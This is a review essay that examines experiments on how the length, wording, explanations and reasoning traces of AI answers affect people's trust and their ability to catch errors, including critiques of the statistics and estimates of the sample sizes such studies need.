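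The evidence that knowledge removes the effect is weaker than it appears in the table. A test of whether length mattered more to some groups than to others was not statistically significant (p < .17), and each combination of knowledge, strength and length had only 8 to 14 students. Across all three groups, including the knowledgeable one, students rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long, although length didn't change how valid they found the message.

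The students were also giving opinions on a question with no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether length hides errors. It does suggest why length could mislead readers of AI answers in particular. A person who knows little about a subject usually struggles to write 160 detailed words about it, but a language model can write that much for any answer, right or wrong. People who learned from human writers to treat length as a sign of knowledge may therefore misjudge AI answers.

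Steyvers and colleagues cite other supporting work, including a 2023 study by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same. They also cite a 2006 paper by Oppenheimer, which gives them less support. Its title refers to problems with "using long words needlessly", not with writing long texts.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

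Since people respond so readily to a phrase like "I am not sure", Steyvers and colleagues examined whether it could be used to convey a model's internal confidence. Their rule chooses the wording from that confidence, p, and two thresholds:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{“I am not sure”} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{“I am sure”} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

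For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.46 would begin "I am not sure", and one with 0.90 would begin "I am sure".

No participant used an assistant that followed this rule. The researchers simulated one with ratings from the second experiment, keeping a rating only if the participant had seen the wording the rule would have chosen. Each question had appeared about equally often with each wording, so roughly a third of the ratings would have remained. The researchers then compared the remaining ratings with those of default explanations from the first experiment.

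| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| **Expected calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
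| People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

Matched wording closed about one to two thirds of the gap in AUC and reduced the calibration error for all three models. The table probably overstates the rule's benefit, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these same ratings. When they averaged over all possible thresholds for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203. Both were still better than with the default explanations, but by much less. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to express more or less certainty, produced similar improvements.

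The rule didn't improve the participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which answer is correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which showing people confidence scores brought their trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate. A warning may be more useful outside the laboratory, where a reader who doubts an answer can look it up.

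The simulation also didn't account for length, and a long explanation can undo the doubt it begins with. In the cart example, the long "not sure" version opened by questioning the answer, then argued it was most likely right, and ended by saying the carts would indeed have the same velocity. An assistant using the rule might need to keep its explanations short when it is unsure, but the researchers didn't compare lengths under the rule.

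### How far the result reaches

The participants were laypeople, and most of them couldn't have answered the questions alone. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without specialist knowledge got about 35% of similar questions right. Such readers have little to judge an answer by except its form, so the study may overstate the effect of length on people who know the subject. It found no evidence that participants who rated their own expertise above 50% were better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest). But these were self-ratings, and the study had no group of actual experts.

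The questions were also unusually hard for the models. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. This difficulty exaggerates people's overconfidence, but it should matter less for the effect of length, which the researchers measured by comparing answers of different lengths to the same questions.

Participants saw all three lengths mixed together, and a nine-word answer may look inadequate next to one of 115 words. The effect could be smaller for someone whose assistant always writes long answers, because they don't see that contrast. But even a small rise in confidence could matter a lot if it leads people to skip a check.

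All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the length experiment in the same form with newer ones. Friedman and colleagues used a newer model, but their main interest was whether people catch errors. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, treats the result as a sign that people mistake verbosity for expertise, and suggests that a long explanation may also make readers think they understand the subject better. This is plausible, but participants rated the model's answers, not their own understanding of the explanations. Koch also wants the wider evidence on AI and self-assessment replicated in coding, writing, clinical reasoning and workplace decisions before anyone generalises from it.

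Two recent experiments recorded the length of AI text while studying something else, and found no clear effect of length. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), adapting a chatbot's answers to the user's context made them 21 words longer, but length did not predict how far the roughly 400 participants were persuaded. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) checked whether people tended to choose the more sustainable option when its explanation was the longer one. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.84, so a longer explanation could have made that choice slightly less likely or substantially more likely. Explanations in two of its conditions averaged only 29 and 34 words. Neither experiment varied length by itself, and both measured persuasion or choice rather than whether people believed an answer was correct. They are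 a reason to doubt that length matters everywhere, but they don't contradict Steyvers and colleagues.

Shorter answers can also gain credibility. In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 people asked Google's Gemini about four health topics, and some were allowed or required to adjust the responses, for example by making them shorter or longer. Customization made people find the tool more credible and intend to check its facts more. But the benefit may have come from having a choice rather than from the length they chose.

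Evidence on specialists is mixed. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, assessors compared AI answers about hip replacement with a German medical guideline. An answer twice as long as another answer to the same question had about 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating. The longer answers may have covered more of the guideline, and according to the paper, its analysis can't show that length caused the higher ratings. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, experts' accuracy ratings had almost no correlation with word count (0.02), and longer answers received slightly lower quality ratings.

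The difference may come from how long the answers were overall. Two of the models in the hip study averaged 62 and 78 words per answer, so a longer answer could easily include a criterion that a shorter one left out. The answers about back surgery averaged roughly 300 to 460 words, and at that length they probably already included the main facts.

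## Does length change how many errors people catch?

Friedman and colleagues at the software company SAP tested whether the length of an AI answer affects how many errors people catch, and presented the results at a workshop in March 2026. Participants caught about half of the errors in medium-length answers, but only a quarter to a third of those in shorter and longer ones. The experiment had 24 participants and seven wrong answers, so it was too small to tell whether length caused the difference.

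### A reasoning test with AI answers attached

The task came from the Watson–Glaser appraisal, which normally has 40 questions and a 30-minute limit. Each question gives a short passage and a proposed conclusion, assumption or argument, and the test-taker decides whether it holds up. Specialist knowledge helps little, because the answer should depend only on the passage. Friedman and colleagues used 15 modified questions, three for each of the five skills in the test.

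One item states that freedom of speech is an important right in modern society, and that a country which tries to dictate opinions by law cannot be called a democracy. The proposed assumption is that democracies did not always treat free speech as important. The test-taker decides whether the statement needs this assumption in order to be true. It doesn't, because the statement is about the present and the assumption is about the past.

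For each item, participants read an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from ChatGPT, then answered "Is the LLM's response correct?" and gave a short reason. The researchers collected the outputs in August 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5 by default. The output for the free-speech item was about 140 words long. It contained a definition of an assumption, a note that the statement leaves history aside, a check that the statement could be true even if the assumption were false, and the correct conclusion that the assumption was unnecessary.

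Eight of the 15 outputs were right. In the other seven, the researchers kept ChatGPT's reasoning and planted an error in the conclusion. In the free-speech item, such an error would leave in place the analysis showing that the assumption is unnecessary, but conclude that it is necessary. As with the population figures for Brazil, a reader could catch the mistake from the answer alone.

The participants were 24 to 65 years old, lived mostly in the US and UK, and worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. Most of them regularly analysed information or made decisions at work, and they earned $70 an hour for taking part. They were probably better prepared for the task than most chatbot users.

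### How many errors participants caught

Friedman and colleagues sorted the outputs, which had a median of 70 words, into short, medium and long thirds. They used a regression model to estimate how likely participants were to judge each kind of output correctly. The table gives these estimates with 95% confidence intervals. The figures for discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) were calculated from these estimates and don't appear in the paper.

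| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| Right outputs accepted | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |
| d′ (arithmetic) | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| c (arithmetic) | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Participants accepted 71.5% of the correct short outputs and 75.5% of the wrong ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. They did only a little better with long outputs. With medium outputs, their d′ was 1.0, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

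The negative values of c show that participants leaned towards accepting outputs of every length. Even at medium length, they missed 46% of the errors, although the researchers had asked them to judge every output, and although each wrong conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it.

Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium-length outputs would do best. They based this on Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of AI help with note-taking, in which people preferred more help but scored better on tests with an intermediate amount. By analogy, a medium-length answer might give readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them. The analogy is loose, since the amount of help with notes is quite different from the length of an answer.

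### Is medium length really a "sweet spot"?

Friedman and colleagues describe medium length as a potential "sweet spot". The main problem with this claim is that each question appeared at only one length. If the seven wrong outputs were spread evenly across the three length groups, each group had two or three.

A single easy item could then produce the whole result. Suppose length makes no difference, and people catch a typical error 31% of the time, as they did in long outputs. If the medium third contained two typical errors and one that everybody noticed, the average would be 54%, which matches the published estimate. The thirds may also have tested different skills, since some kinds of question may need longer analyses than others.

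The regression can't reliably separate the effect of length from differences in difficulty between questions. It includes a random intercept for each question, which allows some questions to be harder than others. Friedman and colleagues argue that this keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of length. It could do that if each question appeared at several lengths. But each question appears at only one length, so the model has to assume that difficulty and length are unrelated. With two or three wrong outputs per third, they could easily be correlated by chance. Even if length had no effect, the medium third would come out best about one time in three.

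Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers of different lengths to the same questions. They found little difference between the shortest and longest answers in how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones. In the SAP study, results were also similarly poor for short and long outputs. Its new claim is about medium-length outputs and depends on a handful of items.

The estimates are also imprecise. Detection could plausibly have been as low as 36% for medium outputs and as high as 49% for long ones. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap between medium and short outputs, and about 0.07 for the gap between medium and long. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if length made no difference. With so few items, both p-values are probably too low.

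Friedman and colleagues also report a clear interaction, meaning that length mattered more when the output was wrong. The same rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.3 for this interaction, whether one compares medium outputs with short or long ones. The data therefore fit almost as well with medium length raising the odds of a correct judgement equally for right and wrong outputs.

The statistical model has no term for differences between participants, although each made 15 judgements and some people are surely more sceptical than others. Because each participant saw the full range of lengths, this matters less than it would if separate groups had read the short and long outputs. But people may also differ in how they respond to length, and with 24 participants, a few unusual readers could shift the estimates.

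Reading time is another possible explanation, since participants may have become tired or lost concentration during the longer outputs.

The planted errors were also unusual because the reasoning was always sound and only the conclusion was wrong. Many participants noticed that the conclusion didn't follow from the steps, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others trusted the steps and accepted the conclusion anyway. In ordinary use, a model's explanation usually supports its wrong answer, so the reader has to find a false fact or a faulty step. A longer explanation might make that error harder to find, or it might give the reader more chances to notice that something is wrong. We can't tell which from this experiment, since its explanations contained no errors of that kind.

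Finally, "long" in this study meant at most 150 words, and the AI answers about back surgery averaged at least twice that. The results therefore don't show how well people catch errors in answers that fill a page.

### What the researchers recommend

Friedman and colleagues advise designers to limit output length unless the user asks for more detail. Yet they conclude in the same paper that "output length alone does not reliably improve performance", and that people's accuracy depended on whether the output was correct and internally consistent.

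The data support the conclusion better than they support the advice. Users caught no more errors in short outputs than in long ones, so a designer who cut an answer from 140 words to 45 would have no reason to expect them to catch more. If the estimates were exactly right, detection would fall from 31% to 25%. To follow the advice safely, the designer would need to know the length at which users catch the most errors, and the study gives only a rough estimate of around 70 words for one kind of question.

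Participants correctly judged 71% to 81% of the right outputs but only 25% to 54% of the wrong ones. Much of this gap arose because they tended to accept what they read.

### How large would a firmer test have to be?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a change in length raises the error detection rate from 45% to 55%. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power, and they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent judgements of wrong outputs they need at each length is

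$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.45 and 0.55, the formula gives about 390 judgements per length. In the SAP study, 24 participants each judged seven wrong outputs, for a total of 168 judgements, or about 56 per length if the wrong outputs were split evenly across lengths.

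With 56 judgements per length, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 26 percentage points, such as 37% against 63%. They would miss a real gap of ten points about four times in five. When they did find it, they would overstate it, because a gap has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. So the true advantage of medium outputs, if there is one, is probably smaller than the published 24 to 30 points.

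These figures still flatter the study, because its judgements weren't independent. All 24 participants saw the same seven errors, so one obvious mistake could add 24 correct judgements at once. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of judgements per output and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same output. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 3.3, and 56 judgements would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The true correlation could be higher or lower.

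Researchers could remove much of this problem by writing a short, a medium and a long version of each answer, with the same error in all three, and showing each participant one version of each. Every question would then appear at every length, so its difficulty would largely cancel out. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared types of explanation in a similar way. Participants in every condition saw the same four problems, so differences between the conditions can't be due to some having easier problems. However, four problems are very few to generalise from, and a study of length should use many more.

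If each participant judged seven wrong outputs spread over three lengths, it would take about 170 people to reach 390 judgements per length, or more if the judgements were strongly correlated. Other researchers have run online experiments of about this size. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for checking AI answers, had 162 participants make 15 judgements each. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, had 208 participants. Both sample sizes were chosen in advance to detect a medium-sized effect. By the usual convention, a rise from 45% to 55% is a small effect, so a study of length might need more people than either.

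*Show me the evidence* also had a time limit for each decision, after which the evidence and the AI's explanation disappeared. A similar limit would stop people from spending more time on longer answers. Researchers could run another version without the limit and record reading times to see how people divide their attention.

### Less wordy teaching chatbots

Shortening a chatbot's replies may help people notice faulty logic. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, studied people learning a scientific or technical subject with a chatbot that made mistakes. They tested the effects of making its replies less verbose and of having it express uncertainty. Learners with the less verbose chatbot were better at detecting errors involving logical fallacies.

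Friedman and colleagues only sorted existing outputs, whereas Li and colleagues changed the wordiness of the chatbot itself. But their study was quasi-experimental, meaning that it didn't rely fully on random assignment, so the groups could more easily have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues used statistical methods designed to estimate cause and effect in such data, but these methods depend on assumptions that random assignment would make unnecessary.

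Learners who used the less verbose chatbot did not consult other resources more often. This may explain why the reported benefit concerns errors of logic. A reader can find a contradiction by reading the reply closely, and a short reply has less to read. A false date or formula may look consistent with the rest of the reply, so the reader has to already know it is wrong or look it up. If shorter replies don't prompt people to look things up, they probably won't help much with errors of fact.

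The planted errors in the SAP study were also failures of logic, since the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. Both studies therefore give some reason to think that extra text can hide a logical fault. They don't fully agree, because the shortest outputs in the SAP study did as badly as the longest. But "less verbose" is relative, and a chatbot that normally writes several hundred words could cut its replies considerably and still exceed the 42 to 150 words of the SAP outputs.

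When the chatbot always expressed doubt, learners adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, but the results for learning were mixed. Because the warning appeared on every reply, it couldn't show which ones were wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal needs to be more credible and that learners need help staying engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

The same four researchers had already measured how often learners notice a chatbot's mistakes without any such change. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most participants struggled to detect factual errors even with reading materials and the internet available. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants worked through introductory statistics practice problems with a chatbot that the team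 programmed to make specific errors. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it correctly. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

The missed errors lowered participants' scores on related practice problems. Those who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

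That study didn't vary length, but it gives a more realistic baseline than the SAP experiment. Friedman and colleagues asked people to judge every output, which suggests to them that some might be wrong. The statistics learners had to notice mistakes while solving problems. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the material differed and some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them. Still, a change in length that helps people who are looking for errors may help less when they aren't looking.

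A low baseline also changes how large a study needs to be. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 15% to 25% would take about 250 independent judgements per condition. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% would take about 900, even though people would be catching a third more errors.

### Assigned length before chatbots

Researchers were controlling the length of machine explanations in experiments before chatbots became popular. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people use sets of rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens, or the medicines that suited them, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding in sunny weather, gets spices, or vegetables and grains.

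In one task, participants checked whether a recommended meal was consistent with the rules, which resembles checking an AI answer against its explanation. In the others, they worked out a recommendation themselves or decided whether a change in circumstances would alter it. The researchers gave each participant rule sets of two, five and ten lines, and also varied how many items each rule listed. They recruited 150 people each for the food and medicine versions, but analysed only the 59 and 69, respectively, who passed the practice questions and stayed on task.

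Each extra line added about one second to the time participants took, so a ten-line rule set took eight or nine seconds longer than a two-line one. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy in either version. Lage and colleagues think this was because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any added difficulty appeared as extra time. They had also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left participants who were able and willing to do the work.

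Adding new concepts to a rule set increased response times by around 20 seconds, while adding length increased them by around 10. Participants were also faster when a concept was written into a longer rule than when it was named and defined separately. Breaking an explanation into more and simpler lines can therefore make it slower to check. An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), used only the checking task and also found that more complex explanations took longer and satisfied people less.

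Other early work found that length or detail did affect people's judgement. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people predicted a house-price model's output less accurately when its explanation was longer. They also describe *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015), in which overly detailed explanations increased trust in a system for medical decisions but also led to overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the overreliance but lowered trust.

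A rule set is much easier to check than a chatbot's answer. Readers can take every rule as given and look only for the one that applies, whereas any sentence in a chatbot's answer might contain the mistake. The instructions also matter. Participants in the rule experiment were told to be accurate, and they took longer over longer explanations. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues on chatbot answers, adding a paragraph of up to 180 words barely changed the time people spent. If longer text takes longer to check carefully, people who spend the same time on a long answer as on a short one are probably leaving more of the long one unchecked.

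## Does an explanation or visible reasoning help people find the mistake?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people caught 22% of the wrong answers that came with nothing else and 17% of those that came with an explanation. In theory, a longer answer should make errors easier to find because it usually contains more explanation, which readers can check for false facts or steps that don't follow. Someone who gets only a "yes" has to rely on what they already know. People in the experiment did better when the explanation contradicted the answer, although most still missed the error.

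### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. The participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as "Explain step by step". They changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT provided, the more they could rely on the answer.

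The researchers registered their analysis plan for the main experiment in advance and recruited 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional assistant named Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer was a single sentence, one had an explanation, one had links to three sources, and one had both an explanation and links. The researchers randomly assigned questions to these formats and didn't tell participants how often Theta was right. They produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, so the explanations defended right and wrong answers in the same way.

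The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The d′ and c values were calculated from these percentages and don't appear in the paper.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ (arithmetic) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
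| c (arithmetic) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between columns are more informative than the values.

Adding an explanation made people readier to accept whatever Theta said, lowering c by about 0.25 whether or not the answer also had sources. Discrimination (d′) hardly changed, rising by 0.17 without sources and falling by 0.05 with them, and chance could easily produce either difference. Adding sources raised d′ by 0.49 for answers without an explanation and by 0.27 for answers with one, but only the 0.49 gain is clearly larger than chance. Sources moved c by less than 0.1.

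The rise in wrong answers accepted, from 78.2% to 82.8%, could also be due to chance (a rough calculation gives a p-value of 0.15). Combining the answers with and without sources gives stronger evidence that explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, from 73% to 80% (p < 0.01). Acceptance of right answers also rose, from 70% to 79%.

Participants also rated how well Theta justified each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When Theta gave no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. Answers without an explanation scored below 3, so people evidently liked having one, but they couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Explanations of wrong answers also raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47.

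Explanations also made participants less likely to write a follow-up question, which could matter more in a real conversation because participants in this experiment never saw a reply. An explanation cut the share who wrote one from 71.4% to 28.2% when Theta was right and gave no sources, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. A follow-up question gives a chatbot user another chance to discover an error, so explanations may cause people to miss some errors that this experiment couldn't count. The loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because only 14.5% of a sample of 200 follow-up questions expressed doubt or disagreement. Most asked for related information, such as the best time of year to dive at a sunken city.

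Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People who opened one caught 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any. This doesn't show how much opening a link helps, because the people who did so may already have been more careful or suspicious. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources.

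### Explanations that contradict the answer

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was the paragraph about Brazil. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, but also mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

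People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues planned this comparison, but ChatGPT produced the contradictions by itself, on three particular questions. If people already doubted those answers more, the difference would have appeared without any contradiction. Kim and colleagues also report that contradictory explanations led to less overreliance than no explanation. Measured by acceptance, people relied on 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and about 73% of those with none, a gap that could easily be chance.

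None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a reader who rejected every self-contradictory answer would have caught all three errors without rejecting a right answer. Participants could have done this using only a single paragraph, but they accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

An earlier study also found that contradictions helped some readers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, which based its answers on Wikipedia passages and was right 78% of the time.

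The group with explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for the group without help. GPT-3.5's explanations raised people's accuracy from 61% to 87% when the model was right, but lowered it from 49% to 35% when the model was wrong. At these rates, explanations improve overall accuracy as long as the model is right more than about 35% of the time, even though they make people worse at catching its errors.

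The fall from 49% to 35% is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The comparison group didn't see the model's verdict, so part of the drop may come from the verdict rather than the explanation. The groups were also small, with 16 people each, and a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.10. Kim and colleagues avoided the first problem by showing Theta's verdict every time, and they had many more participants.

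In 40.7% of the cases where people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, they did so because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one deliberately odd but true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, but then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

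Si and colleagues also gave one group two explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. Compared with a single explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. The d′ calculated from these averages is about 0.75 in both conditions. The second explanation seems to have made people less likely to agree with GPT-3.5, without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

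### Which flaws people notice in a reasoning trace

Some assistants show a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that leads to or accompanies an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, revised 2026), Park, Deng and colleagues tested which flaws in a trace people notice. Each of the 800 participants saw one image, a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

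The researchers left some traces unchanged. They altered each of the others in one way, by removing an important step, reversing a claim so that it contradicted an earlier one, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text.

| Share of people who reported an error | All verdicts | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trace | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
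| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers were worse at detecting missing steps (d′ = 0.75) than contradictions (1.5) or invented details (1.4), measured against false alarms on clean traces. A reader can point to the sentence that contains a contradiction or an invented detail, but a missing step leaves no such sentence, and the text around it may still read well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case they hadn't really missed an error.

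This result matters for length because someone who shortens an explanation may cut a step that the conclusion depends on. It would matter more if missing steps were also the most common flaw in ordinary traces. Park and colleagues report that they were in the output of six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of traces. But in a follow-up check on one of those models, GPT-5.2, an automatic judge found errors of any kind in only 23% of traces. Missing steps may still be the most common flaw, but we can't tell from these numbers how often they occur.

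People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, even in traces with no planted flaw. They seem to have judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. That may be reasonable, since reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict probably contains an error, even if the researchers classed it as clean. It is more worrying that 45% of people missed a direct contradiction when the verdict was right. A verdict counted as right if it matched the label in a collection of moral scenarios, and reasonable people may disagree with some of those labels.

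Participants who missed a flaw rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for reasoning traces without flaws. Those who noticed a flaw rated their trust at 1.99. Noticing the flaw may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for flaws.

The researchers also varied how confident each trace sounded by adding or removing words such as "clearly" and "might". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Length can't explain the difference, because the versions differed by only one or two tokens on average. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the text less. However, these percentages seem to include traces without flaws, since they average 46%, compared with 58% across the three kinds of flawed trace. Part of the drop may therefore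 be a fall in false alarms, with people less willing to report any error when the text sounded sure. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

People noticed contradictions far more often in Park and colleagues' study than in Kim and colleagues' Theta experiment (69% against 30%). The studies used different traces, participants and tasks. Park and colleagues asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, while Kim and colleagues asked participants to answer a trivia question and left them to decide whether to examine Theta's reasons. People could also draw on their own opinions when judging moral scenarios, but few have opinions about trivia such as the water content of lungs.

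### Bad reasoning for a right answer

People may also see a flaw in the reasoning and still accept the answer, sometimes for good reason. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked six factual answers, each with a sound or flawed reasoning trace. They accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

The answers themselves seem to have been right, so the 86% shouldn't be read as a rate of overreliance. In the published example, the answer correctly says that Miami isn't on the American West Coast. The flawed trace first places Miami in California, then correctly places it on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion. A participant who knew where Miami is had good reason to accept the answer. If the other questions followed this pattern, the eight-point difference shows that bad reasoning led people to reject some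 true answers, but not whether seeing the reasoning would help them reject a false one.

Several participants in this study wrote that they checked each step of the reasoning, and one wanted the steps set out separately to see where an answer was "going in the wrong direction". Participants' decisions were also affected by a single sentence about certainty at the end of the trace. They accepted 96% of answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when it expressed hesitation. The researchers assigned these sentences without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences contained no information about the answer.

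Sun and colleagues' experiment had no group that received answers without reasoning, so it can't support their claim that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did. One group could press a button to reveal the reasoning, another saw it after a short delay, and the third saw it immediately. Timing had no significant effect, but with only about 23 people per group, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

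Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that seeing a model's explanation of one answer helped people predict its answers to related questions. But people can correctly predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is true.

### One wrong answer in three versions

The question about Brazil shows why an explanation sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. Without an explanation, the wrong answer is a one-sentence "yes". The version with an explanation has 84 words and gives the continent's population as 430 million. If that figure were 300 million, the length and the rest of the wording would be the same, but the figures would support the wrong answer.

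The last column below gives the share of wrong answers of each type that people caught in the Theta experiment. It covers all the questions, not just the one about Brazil, and combines answers with and without sources.

| Version | Figures given | What a reader needs to catch the error | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | A rough idea of the two populations | 26.8% |
| Consistent but false | 213 of 300 million (71%) | Knowledge that 300 million is too low | 16.7% |
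| Contradictory | 213 of 430 million (50%) | A comparison of the two figures | 30.3% |

The two versions with explanations differ by a single number, so length can't account for any difference in how readers respond to them. Both give readers a reason to believe the answer, but only the contradictory version also contains evidence that the answer is wrong.

Whether explanations help overall then depends on how often they give the error away. If q is the share of wrong answers whose explanations contradict them, the share of errors that people catch is

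$$D = 0.303\,q + 0.167\,(1 - q)$$

In the Theta experiment, q, the share of wrong answers whose explanation contradicts them, was about 0.25, which gives 20%. It would have to be about 0.74 for people to do as well as they did without explanations (26.8%). This threshold is rough because ChatGPT's contradictions fell on only three questions. It would be lower for readers who check the figures more carefully.

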